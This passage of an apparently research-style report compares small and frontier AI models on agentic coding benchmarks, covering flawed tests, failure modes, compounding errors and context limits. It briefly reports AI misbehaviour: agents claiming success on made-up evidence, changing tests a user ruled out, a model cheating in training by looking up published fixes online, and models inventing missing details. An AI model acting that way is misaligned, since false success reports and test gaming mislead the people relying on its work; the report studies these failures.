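| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 64.4 | −15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 62.3 | −18.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | 60.7 | −18.9 |
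| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 54.6 | −25.6 |

Every model scores lower on the new problems, but these may be harder, so only the differences between the models' drops are informative. Two of the small models dropped much more than the closed frontier models. MiniMax M2.5, which is far too large for a home computer, dropped about as much as the closed frontier models. Qwen3.5-27B dropped the least of all seven models and finished only 6.4 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, a gap of fewer than four problems.

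The results don't justify lowering every small model's published score by the same amount. Subtracting 25 points would be about right for Devstral Small 2 but badly wrong for Qwen3.5-27B. The results also don't show how far to trust Qwen3.8-27B's scores, because they predate its release.

### Faulty tests

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test may call a new function by a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. SWE-rebench now gives agents the names and descriptions of such functions for some of its tasks.

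The audited tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of its 500 tasks are flawed. If no model could pass those 82 by ordinary means, the highest legitimate score would be 418, or 83.6%. Vals AI reports higher scores for Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Unless it used repaired tests, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the flawed tasks and Qwen3.8-27B at least 12, possibly by guessing details the tests required or recalling the published fixes.

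Faulty tests generally make models look closer together than they are. If a share b of the tasks is impossible for everyone and a model solves a share s of the rest, then

score = (1 − b) × s.

Suppose a large model can solve 90% of the sound tasks in a benchmark and a small one 60%. If 30% of all the tasks are broken and neither model can pass them, the models score 63% and 42%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. Tests that accept wrong solutions can also shrink the gap, by giving a weaker model credit for work it hasn't finished.

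A 2026 OpenAI audit found that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. If all of these were impossible to pass, Claude Opus 4.6's official score of 53.4 would correspond to 53.4 / 0.7 = 76.3 on a fully repaired benchmark. That is an extreme case, because models pass some faulty tests anyway. Still, the small model's 8-point lead in Qwen's table could disappear or become a deficit if someone ran both models on the corrected tasks.

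Repairing a benchmark can also help weaker models more than stronger ones. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.4 Mini scored almost 10 points higher on the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1 than on the old version. Qwen3.6 Plus gained 8 points and GPT-5.5 gained 3, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained none and DeepSeek V4 lost 6. The old version's tight limits on time and memory may have hurt weaker or slower models more.

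### The makers' side

A maker can reply that a benchmark should show what a model is capable of, and that poor settings hide this. Good evidence supports the second claim. On SWE-rebench, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored nearly twice as high at high reasoning effort as at the standard setting. InternLM's *WildClawBench* (2026), a test of 60 long tasks, acknowledges that it ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in a low-effort mode and that the result might not reflect the model's peak ability.

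Frontier models can score poorly even in their makers' own scaffolds. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scores 83.4% on the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, but only 57.3% in Vals AI's run. Vals AI's Codex runs took less than half as long per task as its Terminus 2 runs, in which the model scored 76.4%. A lower effort setting would explain both the speed and the poor score. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* notes that some scaffolds set or adjust the reasoning effort themselves, in ways that a tester can't correct. The leaderboard and Vals AI agree closely on the model's score in Terminus 2, so the 26-point gap between the Codex scores is weak evidence that OpenAI exaggerated.

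The chat template is another source of trouble for open models. This small program, supplied with the weights, turns the conversation and its tool calls into the exact text format that the model learned in training. The tester or user has to make it work with the chosen scaffold. On Qwen's page for Qwen3.8-27B, one user reports that the template crashes if the details of an earlier tool call arrive as a string, which is how OpenAI's widely copied interface sends them. A scaffold that sends them this way would fail as soon as it sent the first tool call back to the model. Another user asks for an official fix for Claude Code, the scaffold Qwen used for most of its coding tests. A careless tester could count such crashes as the model's failures, although there is no sign that Vals AI did.

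The claim that a better set-up reveals hidden ability is harder to judge. An independent researcher, mrguo6221, reported on the Qwen page for Qwen3.6-27B that the model solved 90.0% of SWE-bench Verified in an elaborate scaffold, compared with 67.8% in mini-SWE-agent. The 90.0% figure fell to 88.0% without retries after crashes and other repairs. The solutions are public, but the scaffold relies on about 47,000 lines of unpublished code, so nobody else can yet determine what help the model received.

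Some users accused Qwen of inflating its scores by making the highest effort setting the default. Others replied that Claude Opus 4.6 had also run at maximum effort, which is a fair defense of the comparison. Higher effort also takes longer. On Qwen3.8-27B's Artificial Analysis page, the November scores are 20 at the highest effort, 18 at medium and 16 at low, and the average times per task are 29, 23 and 20 minutes.

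Those times are for data-centre hardware. Qwen ran SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE with a context of 256,000 tokens, more than a single 24 GB graphics card can hold alongside the 4-bit model. The model card has no scores for a 4-bit version, a shorter context, or the slower text generation of home hardware. Each of these differences is more likely to lower a score than to raise it.

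## How do small models fail in the agent loop?

Small models mostly fail in the same ways as frontier models, only more often. As models grow, wrong arguments, missing files and failures to plan a task become much rarer. Acting on unchecked assumptions and finishing too early persist even in the largest models, and they seem to depend more on training than on size.

### Eight ways to fail

The most detailed study of failed runs, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers large models. It examined 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs by seven models that were near the frontier in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each run was labeled with its decisive error, after which the agent never recovered, and with what the agent did from then on. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels.

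The table sorts failures into eight classes, with examples from the date-reading bug described earlier. The last column gives the share of failed runs in which Zhao and colleagues found each class.

| Failure | Example | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed or invented tool call | Calls a test tool that doesn't exist | |
| Wrong argument | Opens the right file name in the wrong folder | |
| Acting without checking | Edits the function without reading the test | 34.4% |
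| Losing the goal | Changes the test, though the user ruled that out | 14.9% |
| Misreading or ignoring an error | Takes a missing package for a bug in the code | 8.5% |
| Repeating the same action | Reruns the failing test without changing anything | 15% |
| Declaring success early | Runs one test and reports that all of them pass | 26% |
| Giving up early | Stops after the first edit fails | 18% |

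The column doesn't add up to 100% because the first three figures cover causes of the decisive error, and the last three cover behaviour that mostly came after the run was lost. In the 26% of runs, the agent claimed success on made-up evidence. In the 18%, the agent stopped soon after the run was lost, which is sensible, so this figure is a poor measure of giving up too soon. The study has no separate category for tool calls. Most of the remaining causes were missing knowledge (24.0%), poor execution of a reasonable plan (8.8%) and obstacles in the environment (8.8%).

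In the terminal tests described earlier, Suvarna and colleagues found that the pattern largely carried over to small models, which failed more often. *CritICL* (2026) compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on reasoning problems and found that they shared eight of their ten most common failures. Different model families resembled each other much less, so a model's maker can matter as much as its size.

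### Broken calls and wrong arguments

To use a tool, a model has to write the tool's name and arguments in an exact format. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 studies of agents. One of them, ToolScan, lists seven kinds of error: too few calls, repeated calls, invented tool names, badly formatted output, and arguments with the wrong name, type or value. Every model it tested made several of these.

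The review also covers the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls, where the best models do well at choosing a single function and filling in its arguments. They do much worse over several turns, when they must track what earlier calls changed, and when the right choice may be to call nothing. A dedicated function-calling mode doesn't always help. In the category with multiple functions, models in that mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models that were simply prompted.

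Small models have particular trouble with the arguments in tool calls. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) used a language model to classify the failed runs of four models. Wrong arguments and unauthorised calls occurred mainly in the lightweight models. For example, a lightweight model asked to cancel an order might pass the words "the customer's last order", or a placeholder number, instead of looking up the real order number. The most common failure in every model was calling tools in the wrong sequence, such as changing a record before making a required check.

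There is a similar difference in file-path errors. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of 224 tasks in building and running web services, Qwen3-8B made 76 missing-path errors and GPT-5 made 19. Qwen3-8B failed about 1.8 times as often overall, so it made roughly twice as many of these errors per failure as GPT-5. GPT-5 and the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder failed more often on the logic of their code.

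The model family affects these errors too. In *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026), 89 to 91% of the Qwen models' failures were runs that completed the sequence of tool calls but gave a wrong answer. On tasks about diagnosing faults in running services, tool errors and runs that hit the step limit made up 65% of failures for Microsoft's Phi models and 37% for Mistral's models.

Compression can change how a model fails without much changing how often it fails. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 25 tasks in Polish. When compressed to 4 bits, the model failed 21 tasks, one of them because it fixated on a tool. At 3 bits it failed 20, but 11 of those failures were due to tool fixation. A second model in the study failed mostly at arithmetic regardless of the compression level.

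A high count of tool errors doesn't always mean a model is weak. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of scientific agents' runs, most of Claude's errors came from misusing tools, because it attempted more complex calls than other models did.

### Planning improves with size, up to a point

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compares sizes within one family on the same 258 tasks, in which an agent works from pictures and chooses among 511 tools. It separates planning failures, in which the agent misses whole steps or gets stuck in a loop, from factual errors, in which it follows the right steps but takes wrong information from a picture. The published figures are shares of each model's failures. Multiplying them by the failure rates gives shares of all tasks, in per cent:

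| Model | Failed | Planning failures | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88 | 45 | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 65 | 20 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 65 | 21 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51 | 12 | 27 |

Planning failures fell by more than half as the Qwen models grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, then stayed the same at 397 billion. Claude Opus 4.5 planned better than both of the larger Qwen models, so there was still room for improvement that more parameters alone didn't bring. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, failed 74% of the tasks, 9 percentage points more than the dense 27-billion-parameter model.

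These tasks depend heavily on pictures, so factual errors would probably be rarer in terminal tasks. Another language model did the grading, though it agreed with human experts on 86% of a sample.

### Acting on a false belief

Zhao and colleagues found that the most common single cause of failure, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning an assumption that the agent never checked. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to create a folder with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The system returned the error "sudo: not found", which means only that the program isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else, where it was useless.

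In another run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder and didn't see an error message until step 23.

Such errors come early. The median failed run had 27 steps and made its decisive error at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16. An agent that waits for an error message before checking its assumptions will therefore often be too late. (How the chance of such an error adds up over a long task is the subject of the next section.)

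Errors were common even in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. The agent reacted to an error signal while it could still recover in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap is to be expected, since a run that ignores its errors is more likely to fail.

Most models respond poorly even to clear error signals. On the scientific tasks of *SciAgentGym* (2026), the median model responded to 32.9% of error signals. It corrected a faulty parameter in 6.6% of cases and switched successfully to another strategy in 15.3%. Weaker models often called similar tools repeatedly.

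### Going round in circles or stopping too soon

Repetition is partly a failure to keep track of what has already happened. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on keeping a count during long runs. The 4-billion-parameter model lost count in 14 of 20 runs, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models never lost count, and the 32-billion-parameter model lost count twice. On *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual test of agents, the smallest models failed most often by hitting the step limit, which accounted for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. When stronger models failed, they mostly finished the task but gave a wrong result.

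Other weak models stop too soon. On *ABC-Bench*, Qwen3-8B ended its runs after about 10 turns, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, averaged more than 60. Across the tested models, the correlation between average turns and success was 0.87. That doesn't prove longer runs cause success, since greater ability could lead to both.

The next generation of small Qwen models seems less prone to stopping early. On *MM-ToolSandBox*, Qwen3.5-9B took 54 steps on average, compared with 41 for Claude Opus 4.5, but completed only 19% of the tasks. This evidence is indirect because the two tests count steps differently, but it suggests that small Qwen models became more persistent before they could use the extra steps well.

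Increasing a model's size doesn't seem to make premature conclusions less common. *ARBOR* (2026) examined the written reasoning of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same questions. Several errors, including working out the same thing twice, were rarer at 8 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion, but the rate of premature final answers was the same. The models had no tools for these reasoning problems, so they couldn't run a test to find out that they were wrong.

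Overconfidence makes early stopping worse. Suvarna and colleagues asked three models to estimate their chance of success on each TBLite task before they started. On average, the estimates exceeded the true success rate by 38 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 22 for Tmax-9B and 13 for GLM-5.2. Adding these gaps to the success rates gives average estimates of 80%, 77% and 86%. The small models' estimates were nearly as high as the large model's, but the small models failed much more often. Tmax-9B's extra training raised its success rate but barely lowered its estimates.

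### Knowledge or habits?

Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) presents a coding model with 118 billion parameters, of which it uses 8 billion per token. The model is too large to count as small here, but Poolside's explanation of its success is relevant to small models. Poolside credits behaviour more than intelligence, citing "more verification, less taking things for granted, not declaring victory early", and more persistence. The company's earlier models would declare success when only some of the tests passed, or abandon an approach two steps before it worked.

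If small models mainly lack knowledge, they will need more parameters to store it, but if the main problem is poor habits, training could improve a model that already fits on a home graphics card.

Laguna S 2.1 scores 40.4% on DeepSWE with thinking and 16.5% without it. The weights are the same in both cases, so the 24-point difference must come from how the model uses its stored knowledge. Not all of the difference is due to habit, because with thinking on, the model writes about 249,000 tokens per run instead of 99,000 and uses some of them to work out things it would otherwise have to guess.

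Laguna XS 2.1, a smaller model in the same family with 33 billion parameters, was pre-trained on the same data and scores 0.3%. Poolside attributes most of the difference between the two models to later training, but the larger one also has more than three times as many parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of later training from that of size. Qwen3.8-27B's 42.2% on the same benchmark, by Qwen's own figures, is better evidence that a model about the size of Laguna XS 2.1 can do well.

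*ABC-Bench* provides a cleaner test because it trained existing models further on records of agents at work, without changing their size. Qwen3-32B rose from 8.9% to 33.8%, while Qwen3-8B started at almost the same level, 8.3%, and reached only 13.9%. The habits taught by this training made a large difference, but the larger model learned them much better.

Two further findings suggest that agentic performance depends partly on training. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), which is based on a manual reading of 900 runs, reports that Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, was only marginally better than the 32-billion-parameter Granite 4 Small, and only on a few key scenarios. DeepSeek V3.1 clearly beat DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture, and the paper attributes the difference to V3.1's later training.

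Persistence can also lead a model to cheat. During training, Laguna S 2.1 cheated on more than half of its SWE-bench tasks by searching online for the published fix, according to *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model* (The Decoder, 2026). A small change to the prompt cut the rate to below 2%. Poolside also reports that in unfamiliar scaffolds the model may call a tool the way it learned to in training instead of following the definition provided. It usually corrects itself once the scaffold rejects the call.

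### Missing facts

Some failures really are gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing an option of a rarely used program. AA-Omniscience tests recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Its accuracy is the share of correct answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, where the alternative is to decline. If c is the percentage of correct answers and w the percentage of wrong ones, then

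index = c − w and hallucination rate = w / (100 − c).

Qwen3.5-27B's index of −42 means that the percentage of questions it answered wrongly was 42 points higher than the percentage it answered correctly. The two percentages can't add up to more than 100, so its accuracy was at most 29% and its hallucination rate was at least 42%. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' page in April 2026, answered 57% correctly.

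However, small models can learn to decline questions they can't answer. The three lowest hallucination rates on a later Artificial Analysis page belong to MiniCPM5-1B (1%), G9v3-3B (12%) and G9v3-39A5B (13%), which have between about 1 and 39 billion parameters. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so MiniCPM5-1B's 1% doesn't mean that it knows much. But an agent that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer or ask.

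AA-Omniscience measures only what a model can recall, so it is harder to tell how much a web search would make up for missing knowledge. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, missing knowledge caused 24.0% of the decisive errors. In 57.9%, the agent ignored, forgot or misread necessary information that was already available, which a search would not have fixed. The share due to missing knowledge is probably larger for small models, so they may gain more from searching, but they would first have to notice that they need to. One study in Albayaydh and colleagues' review, NoisyToolBench, found that when a request leaves out a required detail, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it.

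## Do errors compound over long tasks?

Errors compound over long tasks in both small and large models. But success doesn't fall as a fixed chance of failure at each step would predict, because agents repair some of their errors, earlier errors can make later ones more likely, and some tasks are beyond a model however short they are. A good part of the gap between small and frontier models probably comes from errors that the small models fail to repair, though how much is uncertain.

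### Steps, errors and repairs

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Then

P(success) = p^n.

Solving for n gives the length at which success falls to a chosen rate s, which is n = ln s / ln p.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
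|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

A model that gets 99% of single steps right and one that gets 99.9% right score almost the same on short questions, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that scores on short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

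The formula is too harsh on most agents, because an agent that types a wrong command can often read the error message and try again. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the agent repairs. Only the unrepaired errors do lasting damage, so

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n.

An agent that makes an error on 5% of steps and repairs none of them completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it succeeds 61% of the time. Halving the error rate has the same effect as halving the share of errors left unrepaired, so you can't tell from a low success rate alone whether an agent needs to make fewer errors or repair more of them. This calculation ignores the steps and time that repairs take. Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be repaired.

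Better repair seems to be one reason why agents have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compares failed runs by GPT-4 with runs by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Repair also depends on feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by rechecking it without outside information. The same model may therefore have a high r in a project with good tests and a low r in a project with none.

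### Do agents have a half-life?

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, which is why METR measures their length by how long people take. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of this human time, provided it hasn't failed already. That chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

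P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the human time for the task and h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon, or 19 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be less than a minute.

Ord thought that such a pattern would be indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fitted the pattern fairly well. Its horizons were 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which is close to the predicted 0.32 given how noisy the data are.

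Other results fit the half-life model less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model's constant hazard predicts about three times. The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about 11 times shorter. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

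In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the scale, and k determines whether the hazard is constant (k = 1), rising (k > 1) or falling (k < 1). k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Ord interprets this to mean that an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the next.

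The choice of curve matters most to someone who needs high reliability. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though the two fit the data about equally well. The uncertainty is already large at 80% reliability. The earlier rough estimate for a model twelve months behind the frontier was a 50% horizon of 2 hours. With that estimate, the half-life model would give an 80% horizon of 39 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 80% to 50% horizon would give 11 minutes.

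### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A falling hazard would be odd if errors compound, but Ord had raised another explanation in a footnote to the original paper. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

Suppose 40% of the tasks at every length are hard, with the agent having a half-life of 30 minutes on them, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. The hazard is constant within each task. Yet the agent's overall success rate drops to 80% at 28 minutes, mainly because of the hard tasks, and doesn't reach 50% until 4 hours 46 minutes. Those figures are almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5's. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from easy tasks, so the agent seems to become more reliable as it works even though it doesn't.

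*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that whenever METR's fitted curve has an 80% horizon no more than a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, either a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards or tasks in which the hazard rises could have produced it. The curve alone is therefore no evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

Running the same tasks more than once helps show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task, but if it rises as the agent works, the two-hour task should be harder. Zhao made this comparison with METR's records and found no clear signs of a falling hazard in any model. The results suggested a rising hazard for all five of the best models in the older data.

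This is still weak support for compounding. In the newer data, only three of the five frontier models that Zhao could test in the same way gave that result, and the sign of a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. A rising hazard could simply mean that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as difficult for an agent.

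Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent. Success therefore depends a good deal on the task, and less on bad luck along the way than the simple formula implies.

### Adding numbers, turn after turn

Sinha and colleagues removed differences in difficulty altogether. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−5), the correct replies are 12 and 7. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

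The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first step. By turn 15, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right. In both families, the larger models kept their totals correct for much longer than the smaller ones.

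A steady 99% per turn would have lasted 69 turns. To drop below 50% within 15, Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have averaged less than about 95.5%, so it got worse as it went along. (The test counts a run as failed from the first wrong total, even if the model later corrects itself.)

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, the smaller models still did worse than at the start because the input was longer, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate. As the share of wrong replies rose, accuracy fell in every model tested without reasoning, including the very large ones. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes once its context contains its own earlier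 mistakes. They suspect it comes from training models to predict likely text, since another wrong total is a likely continuation of a series of wrong totals.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, they were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of their earlier answers. Another possible reason is that the set-up deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which made each turn more independent of the last. Telling models to check their own totals worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen models often made mistakes while checking.

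Reasoning also let models do more steps in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models several words at once and asked for the total, Qwen3-32B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words with 80% accuracy without reasoning. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100 words, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. These models are all from 2025, but the results suggest that comparing a small model without reasoning to a frontier model with it would exaggerate the effect of size.

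Qwen3.8-27B reasons by default, so it may have less trouble with self-conditioning than these older models did without reasoning. But an agent's errors can also change its environment. If it edits the wrong file, that file is still wrong at the next step, however carefully the model reasons.

It is unclear how often self-conditioning ruins real agent runs. Sinha and colleagues searched an existing collection of failed runs for agents that kept repeating their mistakes. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household. These are rough estimates because agents can get stuck in a loop for other reasons.

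### A wrong number that stays wrong

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* tested the same four sizes of Qwen3, compressed to 4 bits and without reasoning, on a task of 400 easy bookkeeping steps. At each step the model had to number a record, add two integers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Some skills held up better than others. The 8-billion-parameter model's error rate on the current record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step in every part of the run, close to the constant rate that the simple formula assumes. At 0.4%, it would have a 20% chance of completing all 400 steps without such an error.

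The model's error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. This was partly because some of the later repeats were much further from the original, so the rise doesn't show that the model became less accurate overall as the task went on.

The most useful result for agents came from replacing the model's correct count in its own history, partway through a run, with one that was 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. So r was zero for this error when the model had only its own history to rely on, and close to one when something outside the model kept the correct value.

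### Larger models on longer tasks

The decline isn't limited to small models. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks that were solvable at their original length, by inserting steps or joining several tasks together. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. Performance dropped sharply in all four settings, though at different task lengths.

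With the robot arms, the model had to move coloured cubes by combining four basic actions, such as closing a gripper. The success rates at four increasing lengths, in per cent, were:

| Model | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6 | 40.7 | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3 | 25.9 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

Errors compounding at a constant rate can't explain such a steep fall. At 92.6% per task, GPT-5-mini would have to do about 12 of the shortest tasks in a row before its success rate dropped to 40.7%. The longer tasks were nowhere near that long, since the paper describes agents that manage a single step reliably and fail completely at three. Longer plans must have been harder in some other way, perhaps because moving one cube can get in the way of moving the next.

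The model also could not correct mistakes along the way, because it wrote its whole plan in advance and the simulator carried it out without showing the model what had happened. An agent that could look at the cubes after each move would probably do better. The web and operating-system tests started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a first run, some of them perhaps by luck, so its success rate would probably have dropped a little even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

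A small model's performance does not always drop more than a large model's as tasks get longer. Qwen3.8-27B's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified came from the longer tasks, although memorized solutions may explain it.

### How much of the gap is compounding?

The desktop tasks of OSWorld-Pro give a rough answer for Qwen3.8-27B. The success rates per subgoal calculated earlier were 0.88 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5, so e(1 − r) in the formula with repairs is about 0.12 and 0.03, respectively.

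That fourfold difference could arise because Qwen3.8-27B makes more errors than Claude or because it repairs a smaller share of them. If both models made errors on 20% of subgoals, Qwen3.8-27B would be repairing about 40% of its errors and Claude about 85%. If both repaired half of their errors, Qwen3.8-27B would be making errors on 24% of subgoals and Claude on 6%.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished far more tasks than Qwen3.8-27B, but the two models had about the same share of useful actions. This makes the second possibility less likely and means that errors in single actions explain little of the gap between them. More of the gap must come from subgoals that the small model can't do at all and from what it does after a subgoal goes wrong, including stopping early. The earlier study of failed Terminal-Bench runs also suggests that recovering from errors matters, since most successful runs had done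 so.

Some failures have nothing to do with task length, such as Qwen3.8-27B's trouble with unfamiliar desktops. Suvarna and colleagues ran each of their terminal tasks 32 times, which helps to separate tasks that a small model can't do from tasks it does unreliably. On the easier set, TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B scored 42% and GLM-5.2 scored 73%, but Qwen3.5-9B solved 85% of the tasks at least once. If it had been as reliable on those tasks as GLM-5.2 was on the tasks GLM-5.2 could solve, it would have scored 67%. That would close about 25 of the 31 points between them, leaving about 6 due to tasks that Qwen3.5-9B couldn't solve.

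This calculation favors the small model, because it counts a task as within reach after one success in 32 attempts. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B failed every attempt at 44% of the tasks. Even a perfect record on the other 56% would have left it 6 points behind GLM-5.2's average score. As tasks get harder, more of the gap probably comes from tasks that a small model can't do, however short they are.

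On moderately difficult work, then, small models seem to fail more because they are unreliable than because they completely lack the ability. It is much less certain how much of that unreliability comes from making errors and how much from failing to repair them, and the split may well differ from one kind of task to another. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths, many times each, and planting errors along the way to see which ones the agent repairs.

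## How much of the advertised context can a small model use?

Most current models can find a single fact anywhere in a long text, but small models make many more mistakes at detailed work well before their context is full. Frontier models also get worse as inputs grow, but they start from a higher level. Long agent runs therefore need a way to keep the context short. Most methods save tokens without changing the success rate. In one company's test of its own product, however, summaries raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on long coding tasks from 41% to 53%.

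### How a run fills the context

Everything an agent reads and writes stays in its context unless the scaffold removes it. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, 100 steps add

100 × 2,000 = 200,000 tokens,

out of the 262,144 that Qwen3.8-27B supports natively. The context overflows at step 132. On a single 24 GB card, which has room for about 95,000 tokens beside the 4-bit model, it overflows at step 48.

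Most of the text in an agent's context comes from tools. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool output made up about 84% of an average turn in a software agent's runs. Qwen3.8-27B also keeps its reasoning from all earlier messages by default, which Qwen recommends for agents because it makes their decisions more consistent.

Qwen gives one million tokens as the upper limit, but reaching it requires a technique called YaRN. The model encodes a token's position by rotating some of the numbers that represent the token, and the angles grow with the position. A text longer than those used in training therefore produces angles that did not occur in training. YaRN slows some of the rotations so that the angles in a longer text stay within the trained range. A YaRN factor of 4 raises the limit from 262,144 tokens to 1,048,576.

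Qwen warns that the main open-source programs apply the same YaRN factor to every input, however short, and that this may make the model worse on shorter texts. The model card gives no figure for this loss. Qwen advises users to switch YaRN on only when they need it, and to choose a factor of 2 if their texts typically run to about 524,288 tokens. A million tokens of cache also take 65.5 GB of memory, or 32.8 GB at 8 bits, so even two 24 GB cards can't hold them alongside the 4-bit model.

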